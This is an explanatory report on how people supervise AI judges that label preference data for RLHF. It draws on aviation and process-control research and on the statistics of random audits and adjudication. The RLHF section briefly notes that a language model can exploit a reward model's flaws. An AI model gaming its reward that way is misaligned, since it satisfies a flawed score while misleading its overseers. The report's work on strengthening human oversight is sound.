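# Remedies from aviation and process control for people who supervise AI feedback

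## What people still do when an AI judges the training data

Developers train chat assistants partly on judgements about which of two answers is better. People made these judgements at first, but since 2022 AI models have taken over many of them. Some of the people who remain now check the AI's choices instead of making their own. Researchers have studied that kind of job for decades in process plants, cockpits and airport security lanes, where people who watch over a reliable machine can lose skill and overlook its failures. Some of the remedies from this research may suit people who supervise AI training, but how well depends on what those people still do.

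### How a preference label trains a model

A preference label is a judgement about which of two model answers to the same prompt is better. Developers use these labels as training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The label records that the user preferred the second answer.

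Training then takes two steps. The developer first fits a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a numerical score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. The developer adjusts the network to make the labels people gave as probable as possible under this formula. In the second step, the developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and training can lead the language model to write answers that exploit the reward model's flaws. The whole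 procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Wrong labels do the most harm when they follow a pattern. Scattered mistakes tend to make the reward model's scores less precise. But if the labels repeatedly favour, say, confident answers over correct ones, the reward model learns that preference and the language model learns to satisfy it.

### The move to AI feedback

RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels. AI feedback replaces human labels with preference labels or scores from an AI model, the AI judge, often based on written principles. The method took its name from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic. Bai and colleagues wrote roughly ten short principles, which they called a constitution. A model first criticised and revised its own answers using these principles. It then produced pairs of answers to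 harmful prompts, and an AI judge picked the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. The AI labels covered only harmlessness. People still provided the labels for helpfulness, and crowdworkers compared the finished models. Bai and colleagues warned that their approach automates decisions further and might obscure them.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google directly compared human and AI labels across tasks. For summaries, human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI feedback to a baseline trained without feedback 71% of the time, against 73% for the model trained on human feedback. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither gap was statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, against 76% of the human-feedback model's. Mixing the two kinds of label brought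 no gain over human labels alone, though Lee and colleagues thought other set-ups might. The tasks were fairly short and an ordinary reader could assess them, and human evaluators' judgments were the standard throughout.

Practitioners have since settled on mixing human and AI labels. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, advises newcomers to start with AI feedback, which costs far less, and expects larger operations to add human labels eventually. He describes research that sends a set of difficult items to people and the bulk to an AI judge. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. This means that an AI judge's mistakes in the reward model's training data tend to repeat. Lambert adds that no study has found the best balance of human and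 AI labels across a broad range of tasks.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such mixture in detail. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million for training. The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. People verified a "gold" set under a strict protocol, and AI judges labelled a larger "silver" set using similar gold pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. They then fetched more pairs for AI labelling, up to eight similar pairs for each gold pair the model got wrong but only one for each it got right with 95% confidence. The second stage handled tens of millions of pairs with no human annotation. Where the reward model's confidence passed a threshold, the team kept the existing label without further checks.

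That rule is a sensible way to allocate effort, but it leaves the AI judge's confident mistakes uncorrected. A routine item is a comparison that the judge labels with confidence and that would not normally reach a person.

### Which jobs are left, and who reports on them

People still write the principles. Bai and colleagues chose theirs for research, in what they called a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a wider group of people should choose them again before anyone relied on them. Since late 2024, developers have also used rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for a single prompt. One language model often drafts the rubric and another scores answers against it, so people may write only the instructions for drafting it.

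People also validate the AI judge by comparing its choices with human labels on a sample. Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 comparisons they wrote themselves. Lee and colleagues used 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples per task, but for summaries they kept only examples where the human annotator was highly confident, so their agreement figure there applies to the clearer cases.

People continue the validation with spot checks while the pipeline runs. After every round of the first stage, the Skywork team compared results with an internal set of human labels, but they used the score only as a reference and let the pipeline proceed regardless. Finally, developers can ask a person to settle items that AI judges disagree on or that look hard. In this report, a supervisor is anyone who checks, corrects or audits an AI judge's labels in any of these ways.

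Anthropic discloses little about how it fills these jobs. The system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, has one short paragraph on crowd workers, who help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The paragraph omits how many workers there were, what share of the labels they produced, and whether they saw an AI's verdict before giving their own. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data and AI-generated data among the training material, but gives no breakdown of human and AI labels. OpenAI or Google may describe their own practices differently.

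### An example pipeline

Without published figures, this example uses invented ones. Suppose an AI judge labels 100,000 comparisons in each training round, and ten supervisors can review 200 items each, or 2,000 in total. Suppose also that the judge is wrong on 2% of routine items, though real rates will vary with the task and the judge.

If nearly all the comparisons are routine, about 2,000 wrong labels enter the training data every round. Supervisors who drew their 2,000 items at random would see roughly 40 of those errors, or four each. Even if they caught all 40, about 1,960 would remain, so review on this scale cannot clean the data. It is useful because it shows the developer how often the judge errs and on what sort of item, which helps the developer decide whether to rewrite a principle or replace the judge. A developer who sends the supervisors only disputed items doesn't learn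 this about routine ones, because no person sees them.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of what happens to such supervisors, concerns process plants, with some examples from flight decks. It begins with an engineer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove him from the system. The engineer automates whatever he can specify, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operator also has two new duties, watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

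Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. A veteran who has spent years only watching may have become a novice again, and he takes over when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge made the same case for knowledge. People recall best what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching cannot replace. She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. The same could happen with AI feedback, where today's supervisors may have labelled thousands of pairs by hand but their successors may never have done so.

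People do badly at monitoring for a different reason, which is that their attention lapses. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening. Making operators keep a log does not fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also saw a deeper difficulty, which is that the machine has the job because it decides faster and uses more information than a person can. The operator therefore cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She asked on what basis people can accept or reject decisions that human judgement was not good enough to make. This is only partly a problem for preference labels, because for many prompts people's considered judgement is itself the standard. It is a bigger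 problem where the answers are long or technical and the AI judge knows more than the supervisor.

She recommended alarms for rare events, with alarms on the alarms if necessary, and automatic shutdown where shutting down is cheap and simple. If a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. To preserve skill, she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies. She rejected the popular idea of artificially raising the machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because she thought they would stop trusting the system. She ended by remarking that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person, may require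 the greatest spending on training.

Bainbridge ran no experiment for the paper; she reasoned from other people's studies and from cases. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 retrospective that borrows her title, Strauch judged the problems still unresolved and found 1,800 scholarly works that cited her paper. Citations measure influence, but better evidence for her argument comes from an experiment by Wickens and Kessel that Strauch describes. Operators detected system failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored an automated one.

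The literature on office work with AI is mostly commentary so far. In the blog post *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen concedes that people who check AI agents usually have more time to act than a plant operator, who may have only seconds. He expects employers' demands for speed to put much of the same time pressure on them. He may be right, but he offers no measurements.

### Three losses and five remedies

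Bainbridge's argument covers two losses. AI feedback adds a third, which mattered less in a plant, where people could read gauges and test the product.

Skill is the ability to tell the better answer from the worse without help, and attention is using that ability on the item at hand. If supervisors in the example pipeline flagged 20 of the 40 errors in their random sample, the developer would put the judge's error rate at 1% when it is really 2%. The developer could not tell from the count alone whether the supervisors had failed to recognise the other 20 errors or had barely read those items. More practice might help in the first case and do little in the second.

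The third loss is evidence independent of the AI. A supervisor who sees the AI's verdict first and agrees with it on 98% of items may be confirming a good judge or deferring to a poor one. Skill and attention do not solve this if the verdict shapes what people look for, or if they never see routine items. A blind label, which a person gives before seeing the verdict, avoids the first problem. But even a blind label may still not be fully independent of AI. Under the Skywork protocol, annotators could consult AI assistants but not rely on them entirely, and the results still counted as human annotation.

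Aviation and process control offer five remedies for these losses. No published controlled trial appears to have tested any of them in an AI-feedback pipeline, so the case for each rests on measurements from other settings. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, human-factors specialists Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) also warn that their field's standard tools, including training and procedures, are "ironies", meaning solutions that make the problem worse.

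- Regular labelling by hand, in which supervisors judge some pairs from scratch, addresses skill.
- A random quota, meaning a fixed share of routine items that people must label, addresses the loss of independent evidence, provided the labels are blind.
- Graded and adaptive automation, in which the AI judge does less of the task or hands it back at times, addresses attention and to some extent skill.
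- Seeded errors, which are labels known to be wrong and placed among real items, address attention by testing or training it.
- Rotation of roles, in which people move between labelling, checking and writing principles, addresses attention over a working day and skill over months.

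## The case for regular practice at labelling by hand

Bainbridge advised giving operators hands-on control in every shift, and regular labelling by hand applies that advice to AI feedback. It costs more than having the AI judge compare every pair of answers, but it should help supervisors keep the ability to see why one answer is better, so that they can dispute a wrong verdict.

Airlines and their regulators have argued over the same remedy for years. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), from a regional safety group for the Americas, reports data from three large airlines whose pilots flew by hand for less than five minutes of a flight on average. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regards the resulting loss of skill as a safety problem. Its advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) cites accident and incident data as evidence that pilots' hand flying has deteriorated.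 An earlier FAA safety alert, *SAFO 17007* (2017), told airlines to treat hand flying as the foundation for other technical flying skills. The largest US pilots' union agrees, and in Flying's *Union Urges ‘Back-to-Basics’ Approach to Pilot Skills* its vice president calls for regular hand flying throughout a pilot's career. Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, says in Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) that pilots lose skills they don't use.

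Some want employers to require practice, partly because the people who most need it may avoid it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), an article in the aviation training press, includes an airline's comment that its less experienced pilots practise hand flying less than its experienced ones.

### Skills that last and skills that fade

Some skills survive long neglect better than others. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient on instruments, stopped their flying for four months and then tested them again. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots' hand-eye skills (scanning the instruments and working the controls) had lasted surprisingly well, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. These cognitive skills included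 recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising that something was wrong.

Casner and colleagues see this difference in today's licensing rules. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months. So aviation already requires recent practice of a cognitive skill, though only at a minimal level.

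Airline pilots rarely spend four months away from the cockpit, but while they sit there the automation does the flying. They can stay in practice either by switching it off now and then or by following its work closely enough to keep doing the thinking themselves. Casner and colleagues tested how well pilots' skills had survived under these conditions.

### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

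The team recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, seven captains and nine first officers, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours each. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches, in which the crew abandons a landing and climbs away. They did so with three levels of help:

- With full automation, the autopilot flew the aircraft. The pilots used this setting only for the arrival.
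- With manual control, the pilots moved the controls themselves but followed a flight director, a display that tells the pilot which control inputs to make.
- With raw data, they had neither autopilot nor flight director and flew from the basic instruments.

A copilot who was working with the experimenters carried out tasks on request but offered no advice.

Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots' hand-eye skills were rusty but serviceable. On the arrival, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions with full automation, 11 with manual control and 7 with raw data. Those differences were not statistically significant, and recent practice made no significant difference on the arrival or the approach. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever switched everything off to keep their skills up. The only significant effect was in the missed approach, where pilots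 missed 2 of 32 speed assignments in one hand-flown condition and 12 of 32 in the other. The paper's table lists the 12 errors under raw data, but its text places them under flying with the flight director, so it is unclear which condition was worse.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. A flight management computer normally stores the whole route and guides the aircraft from one point to the next. Without it, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and a chart, a skill all 16 had learned but none had practised recently. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, and fifteen reached it. After that, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading away from it, four failed to set the final approach course and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four pilots read out an instruction to descend and then did not descend, missing 5 of the 32 altitudes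 in total. Only one pilot finished without any of the listed errors. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, but they failed to keep checking the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the immediate task, the flight more generally or something unrelated. Unrelated thoughts made up 20% of the answers when the pilots had the flight management computer and 5% when they did not. Pilots who reported more of these thoughts made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with only 16 pilots the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.1 and 0.8. Casner and colleagues suspect that the weaker pilots had stopped following the route when the computer was flying it, and so had lost the skill. Some people may also simply be less attentive, which would make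 them both daydream more and navigate worse.

In the last part of the experiment the team introduced three instrument failures, having secretly disabled the system that would have announced them.

| Failure | Remarked on it | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
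| All airspeed readings false | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not investigate. All five who did not look at another altimeter left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed reading was false, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

The study is limited because nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, and it had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacon every day. The airport was unfamiliar to most of them and the copilot was unusually passive, so some errors may reflect a hard task more than a forgotten skill. John Hansman of MIT told Inside Science that 16 pilots was a reasonable number for such an expensive kind of experiment, but so small a sample leaves the estimates imprecise. The broad pattern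 is more convincing because it matches the 1971 result, which came from a different design. The pattern is discouraging for AI feedback because choosing the better of two answers involves almost no hand-eye skill. If it carries over, the skill supervisors rely on is the kind that fades.

### Practice that made no difference

Evidence that a skill fades does not show that practice preserves it. In the study by Casner and colleagues, seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes had them practise with puzzling instrument readings, but those seven handled the three failures no better than the other nine.

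Their explanation is that airlines practise a few familiar failures, so pilots learn those cases but not how to investigate a new one. Their data cannot confirm this, because the survey covered how often pilots practised, not which failures they had met. Two more ordinary explanations are also possible.

A comparison of 16 pilots can miss even a large benefit from practice. Nine of the 16 diagnosed the faulty heading indicator. If six of those nine had come from the seven pilots who practised, and three from the nine who did not, the success rates would have been 86% and 33%. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would still have given a p-value of 0.06, just short of significance.

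People also describe their own practice unreliably. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, found that airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence. Yet according to the Flight Safety Foundation, about 75% of those pilots had said they practised these skills often. Either they practised less than they claimed or their practice did little good. The threshold in the Casner survey, "at least sometimes", could also mean one exercise a year.

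The familiar-failures explanation has some independent support. Pilots trained on unpredictable and varied simulator scenarios have coped better with an unexpected event than pilots trained on predictable ones. The FAA also warns that many of the hand-flying exercises it requires are well known and repetitive, and may not measure skill outside those exercises. It adds that accident reports show a pattern of pilots making hand-flying errors in abnormal events because of weak cognitive skills.

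The null result is therefore weak evidence against practice in general, but it is a reason for concern about routine practice. An employer who gives supervisors the same kinds of pair every month may be training them to recognise those pairs.

### How quickly skill fades and returns

If practice is to work, someone has to decide how often. Later research offers some help, though nearly all of it concerns hand-eye skill.

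Ebbatson, Harris, Huddlestone and Sears (2010) found that the way airline pilots worked the controls was related to how much they had flown very recently. Casner and colleagues interpret the study as showing that the pilots were rusty but made few errors that would matter in operation.

In a larger comparison, *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand on raw data. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying hours or time since flight school did. This is the best evidence that long experience does not protect a person who has stopped practising. However, the study compared existing groups, and according to RASG-PA the long-haul and short-haul pilots also flew different types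 of aircraft.

For a master's thesis at Delft, *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, Wijlens (2019) trained 38 complete novices to keep a simulated aircraft level in roll and pitch, then retested them at different points over the next six months. The results suggest that skill drops fastest soon after practice stops, and that people regain it faster than they first learned it. Wijlens thought that plotting the decline accurately would take more participants and a wider range of gaps between practice and retest, from hours to years. RASG-PA cites a 2011 thesis by Puentes, who wrote that pilots recovered up to 75% of their proficiency in as little as five minutes of practice.

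Fast relearning suggests that short sessions could be enough, so regular practice would take little time. But if skill returns in minutes, an employer could skip regular practice and give people a refresher just before they need it. That would suit a supervisor who is about to audit a new AI judge, but not one who checks labels every day, because the judge's errors come without warning and the supervisor needs the skill when they do. A supervisor who has never labelled by hand also needs full training, not a refresher. Casner and colleagues stress that their results hold only for pilots who had first mastered the skills.

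### What aviation regulators recommend

The FAA's 2022 circular describes one acceptable way for airlines to meet existing training rules, but it has no legal force. The FAA wants airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand in normal service, at least periodically for an entire departure or arrival and potentially for the whole flight. It also wants pilots to practise with different combinations of automation on and off. The captain decides when hand flying is appropriate, after considering weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience.

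The FAA wants simulator sessions to include unexpected scenarios as well as expected ones. One example is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without flight directors, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. Separate regulations do require some hand-flown exercises, such as recovering from a stall.

The FAA circular does not set a number of hours for hand flying. It advises airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on validated scientific evidence". This caution is sensible, since nothing in the retention research favours ten hours over five or twenty. Other fields therefore cannot borrow a figure from aviation.

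The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is even more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), it encourages airlines to consider hand flying in training and, when feasible, in service. It notes that the FAA's circular allows extensive hand flying on normal flights and says that airlines should first assess the conditions carefully. It also asks them to use recorded flight data to check whether hand flying makes flights less precise, and to adjust their policies accordingly.

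EASA reports that some European airlines require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. Comparing pilots at the two kinds of airline, or at one airline before and after it changed its policy, could settle the matter, but no such comparison appears to be public. Many airlines may not know the answer even for their own pilots. In the survey of just over 20 airlines that Halldale describes, 30% admitted that they had limited knowledge of their pilots' hand-flying proficiency. The airlines were divided on whether to make any of the practice mandatory.

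Airlines use recorded data to flag flights that stray outside set limits, and the survey also found that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear being flagged. RASG-PA advises airlines to tolerate more variation from crews who are practising and to convince pilots that hand flying will not lead to punishment.

The regulators therefore base their case for practice on accident reports, agreement among professionals and studies of how skill fades. None of these shows that airlines whose pilots practise more have fewer accidents.

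### A practice routine for supervisors

Suppose each of the ten supervisors in the example pipeline spends part of a shift labelling 20 pairs by hand. The research above supports some features of that session better than others.

The best-supported feature of this practice is that supervisors should label blind, without seeing an AI's verdict. Casner and colleagues distinguish between flying by hand using raw data and flying by hand while a flight director gives the commands, and they judge that following the flight director probably does too little to keep instrument scanning sharp. Eleven of their 16 pilots practised with the flight director at least sometimes, and only two with raw data. A supervisor who labels a pair with the AI judge's verdict on the screen, or after asking another AI assistant which answer is better, is like the pilot following the flight director, because the machine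 has already made the decision. The support for blind labelling is an expert judgement and an analogy, since Casner and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of practice.

The simulator training with unpredictable scenarios and the FAA's advice give moderate support for using varied and unfamiliar pairs. A session might include a fluent answer with a false date, two pieces of code, only one of which runs, a polite refusal that ignores a harmless request, and a pair with no meaningful difference. The organiser should use new pairs every time and not announce what kinds of error they contain. Some pairs should be hard enough that the supervisor has to look something up. The pilots in the failure tests usually noticed a problem but failed to investigate it, so supervisors should practise checking answers as well as choosing between them. Any figure for how many pairs should be hard is a guess,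 but if nearly all of them are, supervisors may come to expect a trick in every pair, which is poor preparation for supervising a judge that is usually right.

The case for giving supervisors feedback on their practice labels rests mostly on reasoning. Bainbridge's point that people learn from the results of their actions is hard to apply to a preference label, which has no visible result. A pilot can see on the instruments that the aircraft has drifted off course, but a supervisor who picks the wrong answer sees nothing happen. The organiser therefore has to supply an answer that experienced labellers have settled in advance. Two or three of them could label each pair separately, discuss any disagreement and write down their reasons. The supervisor would see the answer and the reasons only after committing to a label.

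If the AI judge supplies the reference answers for adjudication, the session trains supervisors to agree with the judge, which defeats its purpose. Some pairs also have no correct answer, because reasonable people want different things from an assistant. The organiser can leave these pairs out, or record the disagreement and show it to the supervisor. Marking a defensible choice as an error would teach supervisors to guess what the adjudicators like.

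The evidence is weakest on how often supervisors should practise. The 1971 experiment found a serious loss of cognitive skill after four months, and Wijlens's novices lost skill fastest early on. Both suggest that a yearly refresher comes too late, and a monthly session looks prudent. But neither study involved judging text or compared practice schedules. A developer could start with monthly sessions and test that interval by randomly assigning supervisors to practise monthly or quarterly, then comparing how they do on new adjudicated pairs. With ten supervisors the result would be as shaky as the comparison of seven pilots with nine, so several teams would have to pool their results.

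It is easier to decide whether to make the sessions compulsory here than in aviation. The FAA leaves hand flying to the captain largely because it can be unwise in bad weather or heavy traffic, but a practice label can't harm anyone if the developer keeps it out of the training data. The fear of being flagged remains. If managers use practice scores to rank or dismiss people, supervisors have a reason to consult an AI in secret, and their scores will then reflect the AI's skill. Sharing individual scores only with the supervisor and a trainer would reduce the temptation, though this too is a guess based on pilots' complaints.

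Even a well-run practice session may not make supervisors more attentive. Besides practice, Casner and colleagues suggested having pilots monitor the automation more actively, but they doubted whether people can get much better at that when the automation seldom fails. A supervisor could do well on 20 difficult pairs in the morning and barely read the judge's routine verdicts in the afternoon. The developer could not learn much about the judge from the scores either, because the organiser chose the pairs for their difficulty. To learn how often the judge errs on ordinary items, the developer needs people to label a random sample of items.

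## The case for human labels on a random share of routine items

Collecting blind human labels on a random share of routine items works like quality control in a factory. Inspectors check finished goods at random, including goods that have passed an automatic test, to find out how often the test passes a bad item.

A developer has few other ways to find an AI judge's errors on routine items. The judge's confidence scores point to errors only where the scores are low. A second AI judge may catch some of the rest, but two judges trained on similar text can share a weakness, such as a bias toward longer answers. A random sample can turn up faults that nobody has thought of because, unlike a rule for picking out suspicious items, it doesn't depend on someone's idea of what a suspicious item looks like.

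### What 2,000 blind labels can show

In the example pipeline, supervisors can label 2,000 of the 100,000 comparisons in each round. Suppose for now that they never make a mistake. If the judge is wrong on 2% of routine items, they should find about 40 errors. The 95% margin around the estimated error rate is

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000) ≈ 0.6 percentage points

so the interval runs from about 1.4% to 2.6%. The margin depends on how many items people label and hardly at all on the size of the pool. The same 2,000 labels would measure the judge almost equally well if it had labelled ten million pairs.

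Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. Estimates for individual topics are also less precise. If the developer divides the sample evenly among ten topics, each has 200 labels, and a topic with four errors could have a true error rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. Changes over time are hard to detect too. If the judge's error rate rose from 2% in one round to 3% in the next, samples of 2,000 in each round would show a statistically significant difference only about half the time.

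Suppose the judge has a narrow fault that affects 0.1% of items, such as choosing the wrong answer whenever a prompt uses an unusual date format. The chance that the sample of 2,000 includes at least one of these items is 1 − 0.999^2,000, or about 0.86. But one example may not be enough to reveal a pattern, and the chance of seeing three or more is only about 0.32.

A sample with no errors doesn't prove that the judge is perfect. If the judge's error rate were 0.15%, a sample of 2,000 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty, so 0.15% is the usual 95% upper bound. Across 100,000 items, that bound allows for up to 150 wrong labels.

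### When people are wrong as well

The main weakness of the random quota is that people make mistakes, and when the judge is usually right their mistakes can swamp its own. Suppose supervisors err on 10% of items, independently of the judge, and every item has one correct answer. A supervisor and the judge then disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.6%

The developer would see 232 disagreements in 2,000 items, of which 36 would be errors by the judge and 196 would be errors by people. In four other cases, the person and the judge would make the same mistake, so no disagreement would show. A developer who treated the human labels as the truth would count 232 errors by the judge instead of 40, nearly six times the true number.

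Public datasets suggest that 10% may be optimistic. In *RLTHF*, a study from Microsoft and UCLA, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the human labels in two well-known datasets. The model then disagreed with 25% of the labels in one and 20% in the other. Some of those labels were surely defensible, but language models trained on the data did better when the team reversed all of them. If supervisors erred on 20% of items, they would disagree with the example judge 21% of the time.

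A developer who knew the human error rate could subtract it. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978, gives the judge's error rate as

(disagreement rate − human error rate) / (1 − 2 × human error rate)

With 11.6% and 10%, the formula gives the correct answer of 2%. If the developer believed that people erred on 9% of items, it would give 3.2%, and at 11% it would give 0.8%. Misjudging people's error rate by one percentage point can therefore make the judge's error rate look about 60% higher than it is, or less than half as high.

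No single human error rate is likely to hold across annotators and prompts. In their statistical survey of RLHF, Liu, Shi and Sun note that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. They also ask whose preferences a reward model should represent. Some of the 10% may therefore be differences of opinion rather than errors by either side.

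### Adjudication and repeated labels

A better way to handle human error is to recheck the disagreements. In adjudication, a more experienced person examines each disputed item and decides which label is right. The developer can also collect several independent labels per item and use the majority label. The table shows how these methods would perform in the example, where the judge actually made 40 errors. Unless stated otherwise, it assumes that people err independently on 10% of items.

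| Method | Human labels | Items counted as judge errors | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per item | 2,000 | 232 | 11.6% |
| Majority of three on every item | 6,000 | 94 | 4.7% |
| Majority of five on every item | 10,000 | 56 | 2.8% |
| One label, then an adjudicator who never errs | 2,232 | 36 | 1.8% |
| One label, then an adjudicator who errs on 10% | 2,232 | 52 | 2.6% |
| One label, then two more on each disagreement; all three must contradict the judge | 2,464 | 31 | 1.6% |

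Rechecking only the disagreements gives a more accurate error count than collecting five labels on every item, and it takes about a quarter as many labels. It slightly undercounts, but about 29 of the 31 items it finds would be real errors, so a developer could study them with some confidence. The people who recheck should not know which answer the judge or the first supervisor chose. Letting them record that neither answer is better would also help keep matters of taste out of the count.

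All of these figures depend on people making mistakes independently. A false statement that is fluent enough to fool the first supervisor may well fool the next two. If it also fools the judge, everyone agrees and nobody rechecks the item. More labels of the same kind don't help with such an item, though more careful labeling might.

Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork reward models, compared three ways of having people check preference pairs and trained a reward model on each result. When people saw only the conversation and the two answers, the model's average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points over the starting model. It rose by 1.1 points with AI-written notes on what a good answer should contain, and by 3.2 points under the full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants. Each method used a different subset of pairs, and the choice of subset could account for up to 0.6 points,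 so the 0.4-point gain may not be real. The 3.2-point gain is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that 2,000 hurried labels may be much less useful than a smaller number of well-researched ones. The drawback is again that AI assistants make the labels less independent, though search engines and running the code carry less of that risk.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), three trained annotators separately scored each of 242 customer-service conversations. Cases with high disagreement went to a fourth, senior annotator for adjudication rather than to a majority vote. An annotator completed only 10 to 15 conversations in a six-hour day, far fewer than the 200 items per supervisor in the example pipeline.

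Their results also show how repeated scoring can separate human noise from a fault in the judge. On one safety measure in the telecom conversations, the first annotator's average was four to six times as high as the two AI judges' averages. The other two annotators also gave high scores, so the gap can't be one person's quirk. On a measure of whether the agent achieved the customer's goal despite speech-recognition errors, the annotators' scores differed widely. Their averages for one set of retail conversations were 0.20, 0.65 and 0.26, so a developer with only the second annotator's scores would have drawn a very different conclusion about the judge. Singh and colleagues do not report agreement on individual conversations or how often the senior annotator changed a result, so the study illustrates the method but doesn't show how well it works.

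### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Besides measuring how often the judge is wrong, the random sample can correct other estimates that rest on the judge's labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for this. For simple averages, its formula is the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already knew.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new model's answers to an old model's. The AI judge compares 100,000 pairs of answers, and people blind-label a random 2,000 of them. Say the judge chose the new model in 60% of the 98,000 pairs that no person has seen. If it chose the new model in 61% of the other 2,000 and people chose it in 55%, the judge favours the new model by 6 percentage points. Subtracting that bias from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 54%.

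corrected estimate = judge's average on unchecked items − average of (judge's label − human label) on checked items

The result differs slightly from the 55% that people gave because the sample happened to contain pairs a little more favourable to the new model. This is visible in the judge's labels, which favoured the new model in 61% of the sampled pairs and 60% of the rest.

The 2,000 human labels alone would give a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points, while the corrected estimate has a margin of about 1.4 points if the judge and people disagree on 10% of pairs in total. Without the judge, people would have to label nearly 4,900 pairs to match that. The corrected estimate is more precise because the judge's labels remove most of the uncertainty about the pool, so the human labels only have to measure the gap between judge and people, which varies less.

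If the AI judge is poor, this basic estimate can be worse than one based on human labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore adds a weight that sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. A weight of zero uses only the human labels, and a weight of one gives the formula above.

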